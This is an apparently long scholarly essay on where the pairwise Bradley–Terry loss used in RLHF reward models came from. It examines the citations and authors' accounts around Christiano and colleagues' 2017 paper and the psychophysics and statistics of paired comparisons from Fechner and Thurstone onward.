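# Where the pairwise reward-model loss of reinforcement learning from human feedback came from

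## The pairwise loss, and how descent can be shown

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, and a programmer has to write the rule that determines the reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. Few people could write a formula for what makes a summary good, but most people who read two summaries can say which one they prefer. RLHF derives the reward from such choices. The method became widely known through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and is still a standard stage in training large language models, although developers now combine it with several other methods.

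The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. They then collect people's choices between answers and fit a second model to them, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that its answers score well, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

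In their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take an example from a public dataset of such comparisons. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check. A person picks one of the two answers, and the reward model learns from that pick alone, without a rating or a reason. A comparison-based reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that scores each output and that developers fit to people's choices between outputs.

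The formula used to fit the reward model is short and much older than language models. Statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model, mathematical psychologists as a case of the Luce choice rule, and chess players from the Elo rating. It is also used in economics, web search and the neuroscience of decisions. It is less clear where RLHF got it, and surveys of the field give different accounts. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) starts with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 and continues through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures, economics and control theory. Liu and colleagues relate reward modelling to the statistics of paired comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) places the origin in preference-based reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning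 that dates from 2011 and trains agents from comparisons of behaviour instead of numerical rewards. These accounts need not contradict one another, because they are partly about different pieces of the method. To sort them out, we have to consider the pieces separately, starting with the formula.

### The loss, with numbers

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For one comparison, with r_chosen as the score of the output that the person picked and r_rejected as the score of the other, the pairwise loss is

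L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logarithm is the natural one, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and maps zero to 0.5. Here it serves as a link function, turning the difference between two scores into the probability that one option is chosen over the other.

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.731, so the model gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 73 per cent. The loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313. The derivative of the loss with respect to the chosen answer's score is σ(1.0) − 1 = −0.269, and with respect to the rejected answer's score it is +0.269. A small step of gradient descent therefore raises the first score and lowers the second. The size of each derivative, 0.269, equals the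 probability the model gave to the choice the person did not make.

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability given to the person's choice | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The model changes a good deal in response to pairs it orders incorrectly, but hardly at all in response to pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin.

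The logarithm comes from a standard statistical recipe, maximum likelihood. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole set of choices is the product of the single probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The scorer with the smallest total loss is then the one under which the choices that people really made are most probable. Lambert gives a second notation for the same quantity, log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), and both are common in the literature. The order of the two scores matters. In their earlier paper Lambert and colleagues printed them the wrong way round, and on that version the example above would have a loss of 1.313 and training would teach the model to favour what people reject. (Anyone who copied the slip would at least give away where the formula came from.)

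The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both, so that they become 11.2 and 10.2, leaves the difference at 1.0 and the probability, loss and gradient unchanged. The same holds for any constant added to every score the model gives, so a score of 1.2 means nothing alone, and zero is not a neutral point. If people only compare answers to the same question, even adding a different constant for each question leaves the loss unchanged. Doubling the scores to 2.4 and 0.4, however, raises the probability to 0.881. The choices can therefore fix the spacing of the scores but not their level. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which most accounts treat as the start of RLHF in its present form, dealt with this by shifting and rescaling the fitted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training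 on them.

If the scorer is a weighted sum of features of the answer, such as its length or the number of sources it names, the difference between two scores is the same weighted sum applied to the differences between the features. Liu and colleagues show that fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on feature differences. Statistics students learn to use logistic regression for almost any outcome with two values. RLHF replaces the textbook's handful of features with a large neural network and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. This bears directly on the question of descent, because a competent person could arrive at the loss in an afternoon without having heard of Bradley, Terry, Luce or Elo.

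### The working parts

The loss is only one piece of the method, and the method as a whole involves at least five decisions that somebody could have taken otherwise. Christiano and colleagues took all five in a single system, which is one reason why their paper is a good reference point. The five are these:

- Asking for comparisons. People could instead give each output a mark, or demonstrate the behaviour they want.
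- The link function. The logistic curve is one choice; the cumulative normal curve has nearly the same shape and would also turn a difference of scores into a probability.
- Training a scorer on pairs. A chess federation keeps one number for each player and can say nothing about a newcomer. A reward model learns a function of the output's content, and so it can score an answer that nobody has ever compared with anything.
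- Treating the score as a reward over behaviour. A ranking could have been the end of the matter. In RLHF the fitted score becomes the thing that an agent learns to maximize. Christiano and colleagues worked with trajectory segments, short stretches of an agent's observations and actions that a person sees as a clip, and they added up the predicted rewards over each clip before they compared the totals. For language models the usual practice is one score for the whole answer.
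- Choosing the pairs. Human attention is expensive, so it matters which two outputs go to the person. One can draw them at random, or look for pairs on which several reward models disagree.

These parts can be used separately. Someone could ask for comparisons and use them only to pick a winner, or fit a logistic scorer on pairs of web pages with no agent involved. So a history of the link function is only part of a history of RLHF, and a paper that proposed learning rewards from comparisons may not have drawn on the work that introduced that function.

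### What counts as evidence of descent

The best evidence of descent that a paper normally contains is a citation at the formula itself. It dates from the time of the work, and any reader can check whether the cited source contains the formula. It isn't proof, because people may derive an expression themselves and look up its name afterwards, and reviewers may ask for references that played no part in the work. The wording can help, since a writer who says that a method follows an earlier model claims more than one who calls the two analogous. Christiano and colleagues name several predecessors just after their formula, which narrows the possible sources but doesn't establish where the formula came from.

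An author's own account, in a talk, an interview or a blog post, ranks a little lower. It can supply details that papers leave out, such as what the team had been reading, who suggested what, and which version they tried first. But people mostly give such accounts years later, when they know how the work turned out, and some have a stake in it. In their survey, for example, Kaufmann and colleagues credit two 2011 papers with introducing preference-based reinforcement learning, and Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote both the survey and one of those papers. He is plainly well placed to know, but I would like to see the same claim from somebody else. I would not treat this ranking as rigid either, because a detailed recollection can be worth more than a perfunctory citation.

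Shared people or shared code would settle more than either, because they show how the idea travelled.

A chain of citations is even weaker evidence of descent. Christiano and colleagues write that their way of eliciting feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues, which is direct evidence of where the elicitation method came from. For anything Wilson's team took from older work, the citation shows only that Christiano's team could have come across the idea. Wilson's team may have cited the older work for some other purpose, and each further link in the chain adds another chance of that.

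Formal identity with no citation or testimony behind it is the weakest evidence of descent, because the same model can be reached in many ways. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) cites work ranging from the psychology of individual choice and educational measurement to the axioms behind PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. The logistic curve is among the first candidates for anyone who wants a probability that depends only on a difference of scores, becomes one minus itself when the two options are swapped, and has an easy derivative. Similar aims are no better as evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, is closely related to reward modelling, yet Lambert and colleagues found little mention of it in the RLHF literature, which they attributed to the engineering path by which RLHF developed.

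A missing citation proves little. Hardly anyone cites a source for logistic regression, and an idea borrowed from a textbook or lecture may leave no trace in print.

Three terms follow from this ranking. Documented borrowing means that a citation at the formula, an author's statement, or shared people or code can show descent. Independent reinvention means that someone reached the same formula or method without a known route from the earlier work. Within the field, for example, the two papers of 2011 introduced preference-based reinforcement learning independently of each other, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. A single letter or an old set of lecture notes could overturn a verdict of independent reinvention. Retrospective citation means that later writers name an ancestor, with no sign that the originators used it.

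The *Port-Royal Logic* looks like an ancestor of that last kind. Its advice to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability resembles later theories of expected utility, but it has no other connection with the pairwise loss. Lambert and colleagues use the arrows in their timeline for "motivations and conceptual links" and mark continuous technical development separately. Reading every arrow as a borrowing is a mistake familiar to historians. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, warned in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969) that researchers' expectations can turn history into a mythology of ideas, in which past authors' work is described in ways they could not have recognized.

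Skinner also set a much harder test for influence. The later author must have known the earlier work, and must have been unable to find the idea elsewhere or develop it alone. Almost no claim about the logistic formula could meet the second condition, because the formula was available in so many places. Documented borrowing is a weaker claim, since it establishes only that people took something from a source, not whether they could have done without it.

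### Why there is no percentage

No calculation gives what percentages of RLHF are statistics and psychology, and more data would not change that.

Epidemiologists have met the same problem with diseases that have several causes. *The causal pie model* retells an illustration by Kenneth Rothman, who introduced the model of that name. A lamp shines because there is a bulb, a wire, a switch in the right position, a power grid and a source of power. Without any one of them there is no light, so each is 100 per cent responsible, and the shares add up to 500 per cent. *Educational note* gives a medical example, phenylketonuria, a disease that mainly affects intellectual development and requires both certain genes and a diet high in the amino acid phenylalanine. RLHF also needs all of its parts, because without comparisons there is nothing to fit, without some link function there are no probabilities,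 and without the step from score to reward the agent has nothing to learn from.

The shares can be made to add up to 100 per cent, but only with an extra rule for dividing the joint effects. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the usual attributable fractions can sum to more than 100 per cent and proposes weights that do not, one for each class of causal pie. Estimating such weights requires data on populations in which some people had an exposure and others did not. RLHF happened only once, and we have no sample of histories in which Bradley and Terry never published, so we cannot estimate in this way what difference their absence would have made.

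A count of citations would not help either, because the result would depend on which papers were counted. The geneticist Richard Lewontin raised a similar objection to splitting a trait into inherited and environmental portions. *Diversity and its causes* reports his point that the split depends on the genotypes and environments in the population sampled. The shares also depend on how a historian divides the loss into parts. The loss needs some link function, but the normal curve would have served in place of the logistic, so a historian who listed "some link function" as a part would get different shares from one who listed "the logistic link function".

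Attributing each part separately avoids these problems. We can find out who made the bulb and who laid the wire, even though we can't work out what fraction of the light the bulb provides. Similarly, we can ask where Christiano's team got its link function, check the citation, the team's statements and the works behind them, and reach a verdict that new evidence could change. The answer may be one tradition, several, or no identifiable source, and it may differ from part to part. For example, a team can take its formula from statistics and its way of questioning people from earlier work on robots.

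## What the 2017 paper cited, and what its authors say

Christiano and colleagues posted the first version of their paper online on 12 June 2017. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on it at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. One of their aims was to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which a person can easily recognize but not easily demonstrate.

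Three processes run in parallel in their system. An agent acts in a simulated world and tries to maximize a predicted reward. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip of each pair. A neural network adjusts its reward predictions to fit the person's choices so far, and the agent then works with the new predictions. The person can also call a pair a tie, which counts as half a vote for each clip, or say that the clips are impossible to compare, which removes the pair from the data.

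The authors trained agents on eight robotics tasks with 700 human comparisons each, and on seven Atari games with 5,500 each. The robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on the games were more mixed. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the driving game Enduro it did better than an agent trained on the real score. Contractors made most of the judgements in three to five seconds each, so a task took between half an hour and five hours of a person's time. The authors judged the backflips themselves, making about 900 choices in less than an hour.

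### The names beside the formula

The authors apply the logistic link to whole clips. Write S_A for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and S_B for the sum over clip B. The authors assume that the person prefers A with probability

exp(S_A) / (exp(S_A) + exp(S_B)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(S_A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(S_B − S_A)), which is the logistic function of S_A − S_B. Suppose clip A has three steps with predicted rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and clip B has three steps with predicted rewards of 0.1, 0 and 0. (Real clips in the robotics tasks had between 15 and 60 steps.) The sums are 1.1 and 0.1, and the formula gives A a probability of 0.731, the same as for two answers with scores of 1.2 and 0.2. If the person calls the pair a tie, the loss is the average of the losses for choosing A and choosing B, which is 0.813 here. Training then brings the two sums closer together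 until the loss reaches 0.693.

Just after the formula, Christiano and colleagues name its predecessors, but the names differ between versions of the paper. In an early version of the preprint, they describe the formula as "simply the specialization of the Luce-Shephard choice rule" to preferences over clips, and as "a standard modeling assumption in preference learning". They also compare it with the Elo rating used in chess, but do not mention Bradley and Terry there or in the references. In the version for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, they write that the formula follows the Bradley–Terry model and is a special case of the Luce–Shepard rule. They left out the Elo comparison, perhaps to save space, since they shortened other passages too. The current preprint includes Bradley–Terry, Luce–Shepard and Elo.

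| Version | Bradley–Terry | Luce–Shepard | Elo | Called a standard assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early preprint | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Conference version | yes | yes | no | no |
| Current preprint | yes | yes | yes | no |

The version that doesn't mention Bradley and Terry seems to be older than the conference version. It has a muddled sentence about the robots' reward functions that the authors corrected for the conference, and its acknowledgments list one fewer reader of drafts.

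In the June version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues used a name from psychology and said the assumption was standard. They cited the statisticians Bradley and Terry, whose names are often given to the model, only in revision. We would expect this order if someone on the team wrote down a familiar formula and the team looked up its origins later, but the team might also have known Bradley and Terry's work in June and seen no need to mention it. It is also unclear who suggested the addition. The paper's three published reviews contain no comment on the choice model, so there is no sign that a reviewer asked for the reference.

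The remark about a standard assumption may be the most informative part of the passage, although the authors dropped it. Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that predicts what people or programs will prefer, and by 2017 it had a sizeable literature. If the assumption was standard there, the team didn't need to go back to work from 1952 or 1959 to find it. But the authors gave no citation for the remark, so we can't tell which specific work in preference learning they had in mind, if any.

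The authors use "specialization" only to state a mathematical relation, and they introduce the comparison with Elo points as an analogy, so "follows" is the closest they come to saying where the formula came from. But they used that word loosely in the early preprint, where they write that TAMER, a method for training agents on human feedback, "follows our approach". TAMER dates from 2009, so they can only mean that it resembles theirs. They corrected that sentence in the conference version, which is also where they wrote that their formula follows the Bradley–Terry model. The verb is some evidence of borrowing, but I would not rely on it much.

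The name "Luce-Shephard" is odd in a way that says something about the route. For R. Duncan Luce, the authors cite a 2005 reprint of *Individual Choice Behavior*, a book of 1959. For Roger Shepard, they cite an article of 1957 on stimulus generalization, the tendency to respond to a new stimulus in the way one has learned to respond to a similar one. Shepard's article is two years older than Luce's book, so it can hardly contain a rule named after both men, and Luce is unlikely to have named the rule after himself. Unless the team coined the joint name, it must have met the name in some later work that it does not cite, or heard it from a colleague. The misspelling points the same way. The authors write "Shephard" in the name of the rule and "Shepard", correctly, in the reference next to it, as if they had known the name of the rule first and looked up the article later. (A later paper that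 repeats the mistake may well have taken the name from this one.)

So the team probably didn't learn the formula from the works cited, even where the citation is right next to the formula. Every version cites Luce and Shepard, which shows that somebody on the team knew the formula as a rule from the psychology of choice, but not that anybody had worked from Luce's book.

### Forty-five references

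The current preprint by Christiano and colleagues lists 45 works. Sorted by field, they come out like this:

| Field | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback or preferences | 18 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning and imitation | 7 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 5 |
| Works cited at the formula: psychology (2), statistics (1), chess (1) | 4 |
| Interactive design and evolution | 4 |
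| Software and test environments | 4 |
| Risks from AI | 3 |

Another person might sort a few of these works differently. For instance, Sugiyama and colleagues' 2012 paper, which uses preference learning to do inverse reinforcement learning for dialogue systems, would fit in either of two rows. But the largest group by far would still be recent work on training agents from people's ratings, rankings or comparisons. The authors cite all four works from outside computer science at the formula and don't mention them again.

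The authors cite the four works on interactive design as examples of optimizing with human preferences outside reinforcement learning. One describes Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures together, and another describes a system that helps animators find the settings they want. The authors evidently looked beyond their own field for predecessors, which makes what they left out more interesting.

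The 2017 paper does not cite L. L. Thurstone, the psychologist whose 1927 model of paired judgements uses the normal curve where Bradley and Terry's uses the logistic. A team that had settled on the logistic curve had no particular need to cite him. Its reference list also contains nothing on learning to rank, in which researchers train a scoring function to put items such as search results in the right order, or on dueling bandits, the problem of finding the best option when each trial shows only which of two options won. These omissions are harder to explain, since both fields are branches of machine learning that work with comparisons. If the team had knowingly taken its loss from either field, the passage after the formula would have been the natural place to mention it, so the omissions are some evidence against deliberate borrowing. They are weaker evidence about what one of the authors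 may have picked up from a course or an earlier project.

Neuroscience and economics are also missing from the paper's citations, although economics has its own long history of choice models with the same logistic form. Anyone tracing the reward model to either field would need evidence from outside this paper.

### Citations for the method

Christiano and colleagues are much more specific about where the rest of the method came from, and cite earlier work for particular design decisions. They write that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, on agents that learn from a person's preferences. The way they ask people for preferences closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. They say their method for choosing which pairs to show is similar to one in a 2014 paper by Christian Daniel and colleagues.

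They also explain how their work differs from these papers. Akrour's team asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour, while Christiano's team used short clips. In the early preprint, they estimate that short clips let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's team, with less than ten times as much human work. They note that Wilson's team tested its method only on simulated judges and assumed it could restart the system from any state, so that both clips began in the same place. The clips Christiano's team used usually began in different places, which made the comparisons harder to interpret.

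Writing such a list of differences requires reading the papers with some care. The passage after the formula has no such list. The authors cite two entire books, Luce's and Elo's, without a page number, and they don't discuss how their use of the formula differs from Luce's or from Bradley and Terry's. One obvious difference is that their network has to score clips that nobody has compared before. By the ordinary standards of citation, the authors document the method's origin in preference-based reinforcement learning well, but the formula's origin much less well.

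The 2017 paper also has some personal links to the work it cites. The authors thank Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, among others, for reading drafts. With Layla El Asri and others, Pietquin and Piot had published a 2016 paper on learning rewards from scores, which is in the reference list. Leike co-wrote another cited paper, on agents that incur a penalty for observing their rewards. The team cites it for the idea that a person should be asked a question only when the answer is worth more than the trouble of asking. These links are to research on learning from feedback, and the paper shows no comparable link to the psychology of choice or the statistics of paired comparisons.

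The reviewers grouped the 2017 paper with earlier work on preference-based reinforcement learning. One thought it a trivial extension of existing methods to larger problems. Another hesitated to accept it because it was too similar to earlier work, and gave a 2016 paper by Christian Wirth and colleagues as an example. The third wanted it accepted because the problem was important and the experiments were good. The authors claimed mainly to have scaled the approach up to deep reinforcement learning, so they largely agreed with their critics about where it came from, though not about its value.

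### Christiano's post on comparisons

Christiano had also written about comparisons on his blog about designing safe AI systems. Arbital has an undated copy of one post, *Optimizing with comparisons*. Christiano says that he first posted on the subject in 2015, but that may have been a different post. The wording of this one suggests that it came before the paper, because he describes learning to predict people's preferences and training a system on the predictions as something "we could" do, and he and his colleagues had done it by June 2017.

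He first imagines rating an action himself and finds it really hard, because the right rating depends on what the system is capable of and what else it might have done. Saying which of two actions is better feels much easier. Later in the post he gives a more technical reason for preferring comparisons. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 have to be sensitive enough to reward small improvements, and also consistent from one occasion to the next. If two answers really differ by 0.01 but the rater's ratings vary by 0.05, the worse answer will often get the higher rating. A rater who sees the two side by side has a better chance of noticing the difference.

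Instead of a score, Christiano uses a function C(a, a′) that compares two actions and gives a number between −1 and 1, positive if a is better and negative if a′ is. Swapping the actions reverses the sign. To train a system with this function, one has it produce two actions and adjusts it so that the first would do better against the second, while treating the second as fixed. If the second were not treated as fixed, there would be nothing to improve, because two actions drawn from the same system win equally often on average, whatever the system does.

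This scheme does not require the person's preferences to be consistent. If someone prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences, since A would have to score higher than itself. Christiano treats the comparisons as a zero-sum game between two players, each of whom picks an answer and wins if the person prefers it. A player who always picks A loses to one who picks C, but a player who picks each answer a third of the time breaks even against anybody. Christiano expects training, if it settles down, to end at such an equilibrium. He considers that good enough for most of the uses he has in mind, because no alternative would reliably beat what the system does.

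The game does not appear in the 2017 paper. The paper assumes that a reward function underlies the person's choices, which rules out circular preferences. If we fit its formula to the example, with equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and each choice a probability of one half. The loss is then 0.693 for every comparison, the same as guessing. The paper did keep the general plan Christiano suggested in the post, which was to learn a function that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer and use it to train another system. He called this the most important application of the idea.

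The post contains no choice model and cites none of the authors named beside the formula. It comes closest to the formula in remarking that ordinary scores are a special case, in which C(a, a′) equals V(a) − V(a′), the difference between the scores of the two actions. This difference is half of the pairwise loss, but the post lacks the other half, the logistic link, which Christiano doesn't need there because he treats the difference as a payoff in a game. If the post is indeed the older text, he had the idea of learning from comparisons before he or somebody else on the team connected it with this formula. It would also follow that at least one author's preference for comparisons came at least partly from his own thinking, whatever the team later took from Akrour and Wilson.

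Christiano would hardly have needed a source for the logistic function. He finished a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of what can be learned from data, in 2017 (Filan, 2021), and anyone with that training knows logistic regression. It is quite possible that he wrote the formula down unaided, though his training is no evidence that he did.

### What the authors remember

In 2023, Christiano gave a short history of his part in RLHF. The project began after he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, so the team went from plan to preprint in less than six months. He had considered using a program instead of a person to give the feedback, to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of judgements. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that using real people straight away would be more convincing.

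The paper partly supports this account. The authors report results with both artificial and human judges for the robots and the games, and they used artificial judges alone when they removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The human experiments could easily have been added to a plan that would have worked without them. We have only Christiano's word for whose idea it was to add them, but there is no obvious reason to doubt him, since he credits somebody else.

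He also says he wanted to do the work because he was already thinking about more ambitious ways for people to supervise AI systems, all of which depended on learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that this was impractical. The paper's authors had to convince sceptics that the method was affordable, and they say a great deal about the cost of human time. The early preprint estimates that five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage would cost about as much as the computing. The choice of link function played no part in that argument, which may be why they wrote so few sentences about the formula's origins.

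The rest of his account concerns language models. In the middle of 2017 he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a prototype with an older kind of text network, but it did not look promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving joined the company at about the same time and in 2018 started a larger team on language models, which finished its first project of this kind in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, and Leike succeeded him in 2021. This account is valuable for the later history of the loss because it shows that people moved from the work on robots and games to the work on text and could take the formula with them, but it does not help explain how the formula first reached the team.

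Christiano does not say where the formula came from, and neither does *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the OpenAI announcement that he and Amodei wrote with Alex Ray and published a day after the preprint. It says that the system looks for the reward function that best accounts for the person's judgements. This is a fair nontechnical description of maximum likelihood, but it would fit the normal curve just as well as the logistic. No known recollection by Leike, Brown, Martic or Legg explains the formula's origin either.

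Not much follows from Christiano not mentioning where the loss function came from. He was answering critics who thought that research on RLHF had done more harm than good, and none of their objections concerned its origin. His opinion that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later calls for caution, because it supports his defence. If the work was bound to happen, it can't have changed the course of AI very much. He may well be right, though, and the earlier papers by Akrour, Wilson and others make his opinion more plausible.

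A new interview might not settle the question either. Someone who has seen the formula called Bradley–Terry in hundreds of papers since 2017 could sincerely but wrongly remember starting from Bradley and Terry. Records from the time would be better evidence, such as an early draft, a comment in the reward predictor's code, or the bibliography's editing history, which would show who added the Bradley and Terry entry and when.

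## Asking people to compare instead of to score

The contractors in the 2017 experiments made paired comparisons, which researchers have used since the middle of the nineteenth century, when the German physicist Gustav Fechner lifted pairs of weights thousands of times and noted which one felt heavier. If two weights are nearly equal, the same person will pick the first on some trials and the second on others, and the proportions show how hard it is to tell them apart. Fechner founded psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical quantities, and comparisons like these were among its standard methods.

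### Thurstone's model

L. L. Thurstone had to teach psychophysical methods at the University of Chicago, and he thought lifted weights were a dull subject. As he recalls in *The Measurement of Value*, he began asking his students other questions, such as which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, or which of two offences was more serious. He then made a table of how many students chose each item over each other item. He wanted a theory that would fit the whole table, so that he could calculate a few missing entries from the rest. Ordinary regression could have filled the gaps, but he thought it would explain nothing. After many months he had an equation, which he published in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927).

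Suppose that someone compares two specimens of handwriting, i and j. In Thurstone's model, the choice comes about like this:

1. Each specimen evokes a response somewhere on the person's inner scale of excellence. Thurstone didn't care whether the response was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical.
2. The response varies from one occasion to the next. For specimen i, the responses form a normal distribution, or bell curve, around the specimen's scale value s_i. Thurstone called the standard deviation of this curve the discriminal dispersion. An ambiguous specimen has a large one.
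3. The person picks whichever specimen evokes the higher response on that occasion.

The person therefore prefers i whenever the first response minus the second is positive. That difference also has a normal distribution, with mean s_i − s_j and variance σ_i² + σ_j² − 2rσ_iσ_j, where r is the correlation between the two responses. Thurstone worked through five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, all the dispersions equal the same σ and the correlation is zero, so the standard deviation of the difference is σ√2 and

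P(i over j) = Φ((s_i − s_j) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

If three specimens have scale values of 2, 1 and 0, and σ is 1, the best one beats the middle one with probability Φ(1/1.414) = Φ(0.707), or about 0.76, and the middle one beats the worst with the same probability. The best beats the worst with probability Φ(1.414), or about 0.92. Someone who had observed only the two proportions of 76 per cent could have calculated the third, which is the test Thurstone had set himself. In practice he worked backwards from the proportions to the scale values.

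In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone set his law beside Weber's, on the smallest difference that people notice, and Fechner's, on how sensation grows with the stimulus. His new idea was the dispersion, which Case V mostly discards by assuming that all dispersions are equal. His *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example of the error this causes. Three specimens A, B and C have dispersions of 1, 1.5 and 2.25, with B one unit above A and C 1.5 units above B. People will prefer B to A in 71 per cent of comparisons, and C to B in 71 per cent as well. Case V would therefore make the two gaps equal, although the second is 1.5 times the first.

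Thurstone recommended Case V only for coarse measurement and expected a less drastic simplification to be more useful, but it has done very well. Like Case V, the pairwise loss in RLHF assumes the same dispersion for every answer, even one that readers disagree about.

### Why comparisons might be steadier

Thurstone wanted a unit of measurement for things that nobody can weigh. He did not base his law on a claim that people compare better than they rate, but his formula gives a reason to think they do. He noted that someone who looks at two specimens in a generous mood will see more excellence than usual in both, which makes the correlation r positive and cancels part of the variation. With r = 0.5 in the example above, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 1.414 to 1, and judges pick the better of two neighbouring specimens 84 per cent of the time instead of 76. Separate marks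 given on different days would still include the effect of mood. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, contrast, in which a fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse. For complicated things like handwriting, he expected both effects to be small and set r to zero.

Psychologists later found that people are bad at judging items one at a time. George Miller's 1956 review, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, describes an experiment in which Irwin Pollack played people one tone at a time and asked them to identify it by number. They never confused two or three tones, but with five or more they often made mistakes, however widely Pollack spaced the tones. On average, their answers carried about 2.5 bits of information, as much as naming six tones without error. Yet most people can hear which of two tones is higher even when the tones are much closer together than Pollack's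 were.

People who rate images have a similar difficulty. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), the scale they use can differ a good deal between people, and from day to day for the same person, even after careful training.

A more direct test comes from engineers. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave each of seven tasks to 100 people on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person received, at random, either a version that asked for numbers or one that asked which of two items had the larger number. The team then turned the numbers into orderings and counted mistakes in both groups. For five tasks it knew the right answers:

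| Task | Wrong order, from comparisons | Wrong order, from numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

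In the other two tasks, rating advertising taglines and search results, the team could only measure how often people disagreed. Comparisons produced slightly less disagreement than scores on taglines (29 per cent against 31), and the gap was a little larger on search results (22 against 27). The times are harder to interpret, since someone who judges items in pairs probably has fewer answers to give. Because a set of numbers also contains an ordering, asking for numbers would never be worse if people compared two distances by estimating each one and subtracting. The cities task suggests that they don't, because people who estimated the distances did hardly better than chance at ordering them.

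Using Thurstone's Case V, Shah and colleagues find that comparisons are better than scores only if errors are rare enough to make up for the limited information in each comparison, which is at most one bit. They advise trying both methods first on a few items with known answers.

### Search results and translations

Web search engineers came to relative judgments partly because clicks were unreliable as votes for a page. For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of students using Google. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first much more. When the researchers secretly reversed the order of the results, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, so the students did respond to quality, but their clicks also depended on what else was on the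 page. A click made more sense as a preference for one result over others that the person had seen and passed over, and ranking algorithms could learn from such preferences.

To check this reading of clicks, Joachims and colleagues asked five judges to rank results rather than score them, because earlier work had shown that people make relative decisions more reliably on many tasks. When two judges both had a strict preference between the same two results, they agreed 89.5 per cent of the time.

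Carterette, Bennett and colleagues tested that assumption for search in *Here or There* (2008). Six Microsoft employees judged web pages for 51 queries, sometimes on a five-point scale and sometimes by choosing between two pages. If one assessor preferred a page, another agreed about 76 per cent of the time. When the team derived the preferences from the five-point labels instead, agreement was about 66 per cent. The size of the gap depends on how one treats ties, where two pages have the same label. The team broke ties at random, and calculated that the labels would have produced higher agreement than the direct choices if assessors had agreed on more than about 80 per cent of the tied pairs.

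The choices were also quicker, with a median of 2.87 seconds against 6.33 for a label. But 15 pages make 105 pairs, so comparing every pair would take five minutes, while labelling every page would take about a minute and a half. Carterette and colleagues found ways to cut the number of comparisons to about 40, which would take just under two minutes, partly by assuming that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C. This held for more than 99 per cent of triplets, so the circular preferences that Christiano allowed for in his blog post were rare here, though relevance to a query is simpler to judge than much of what people assess in RLHF.

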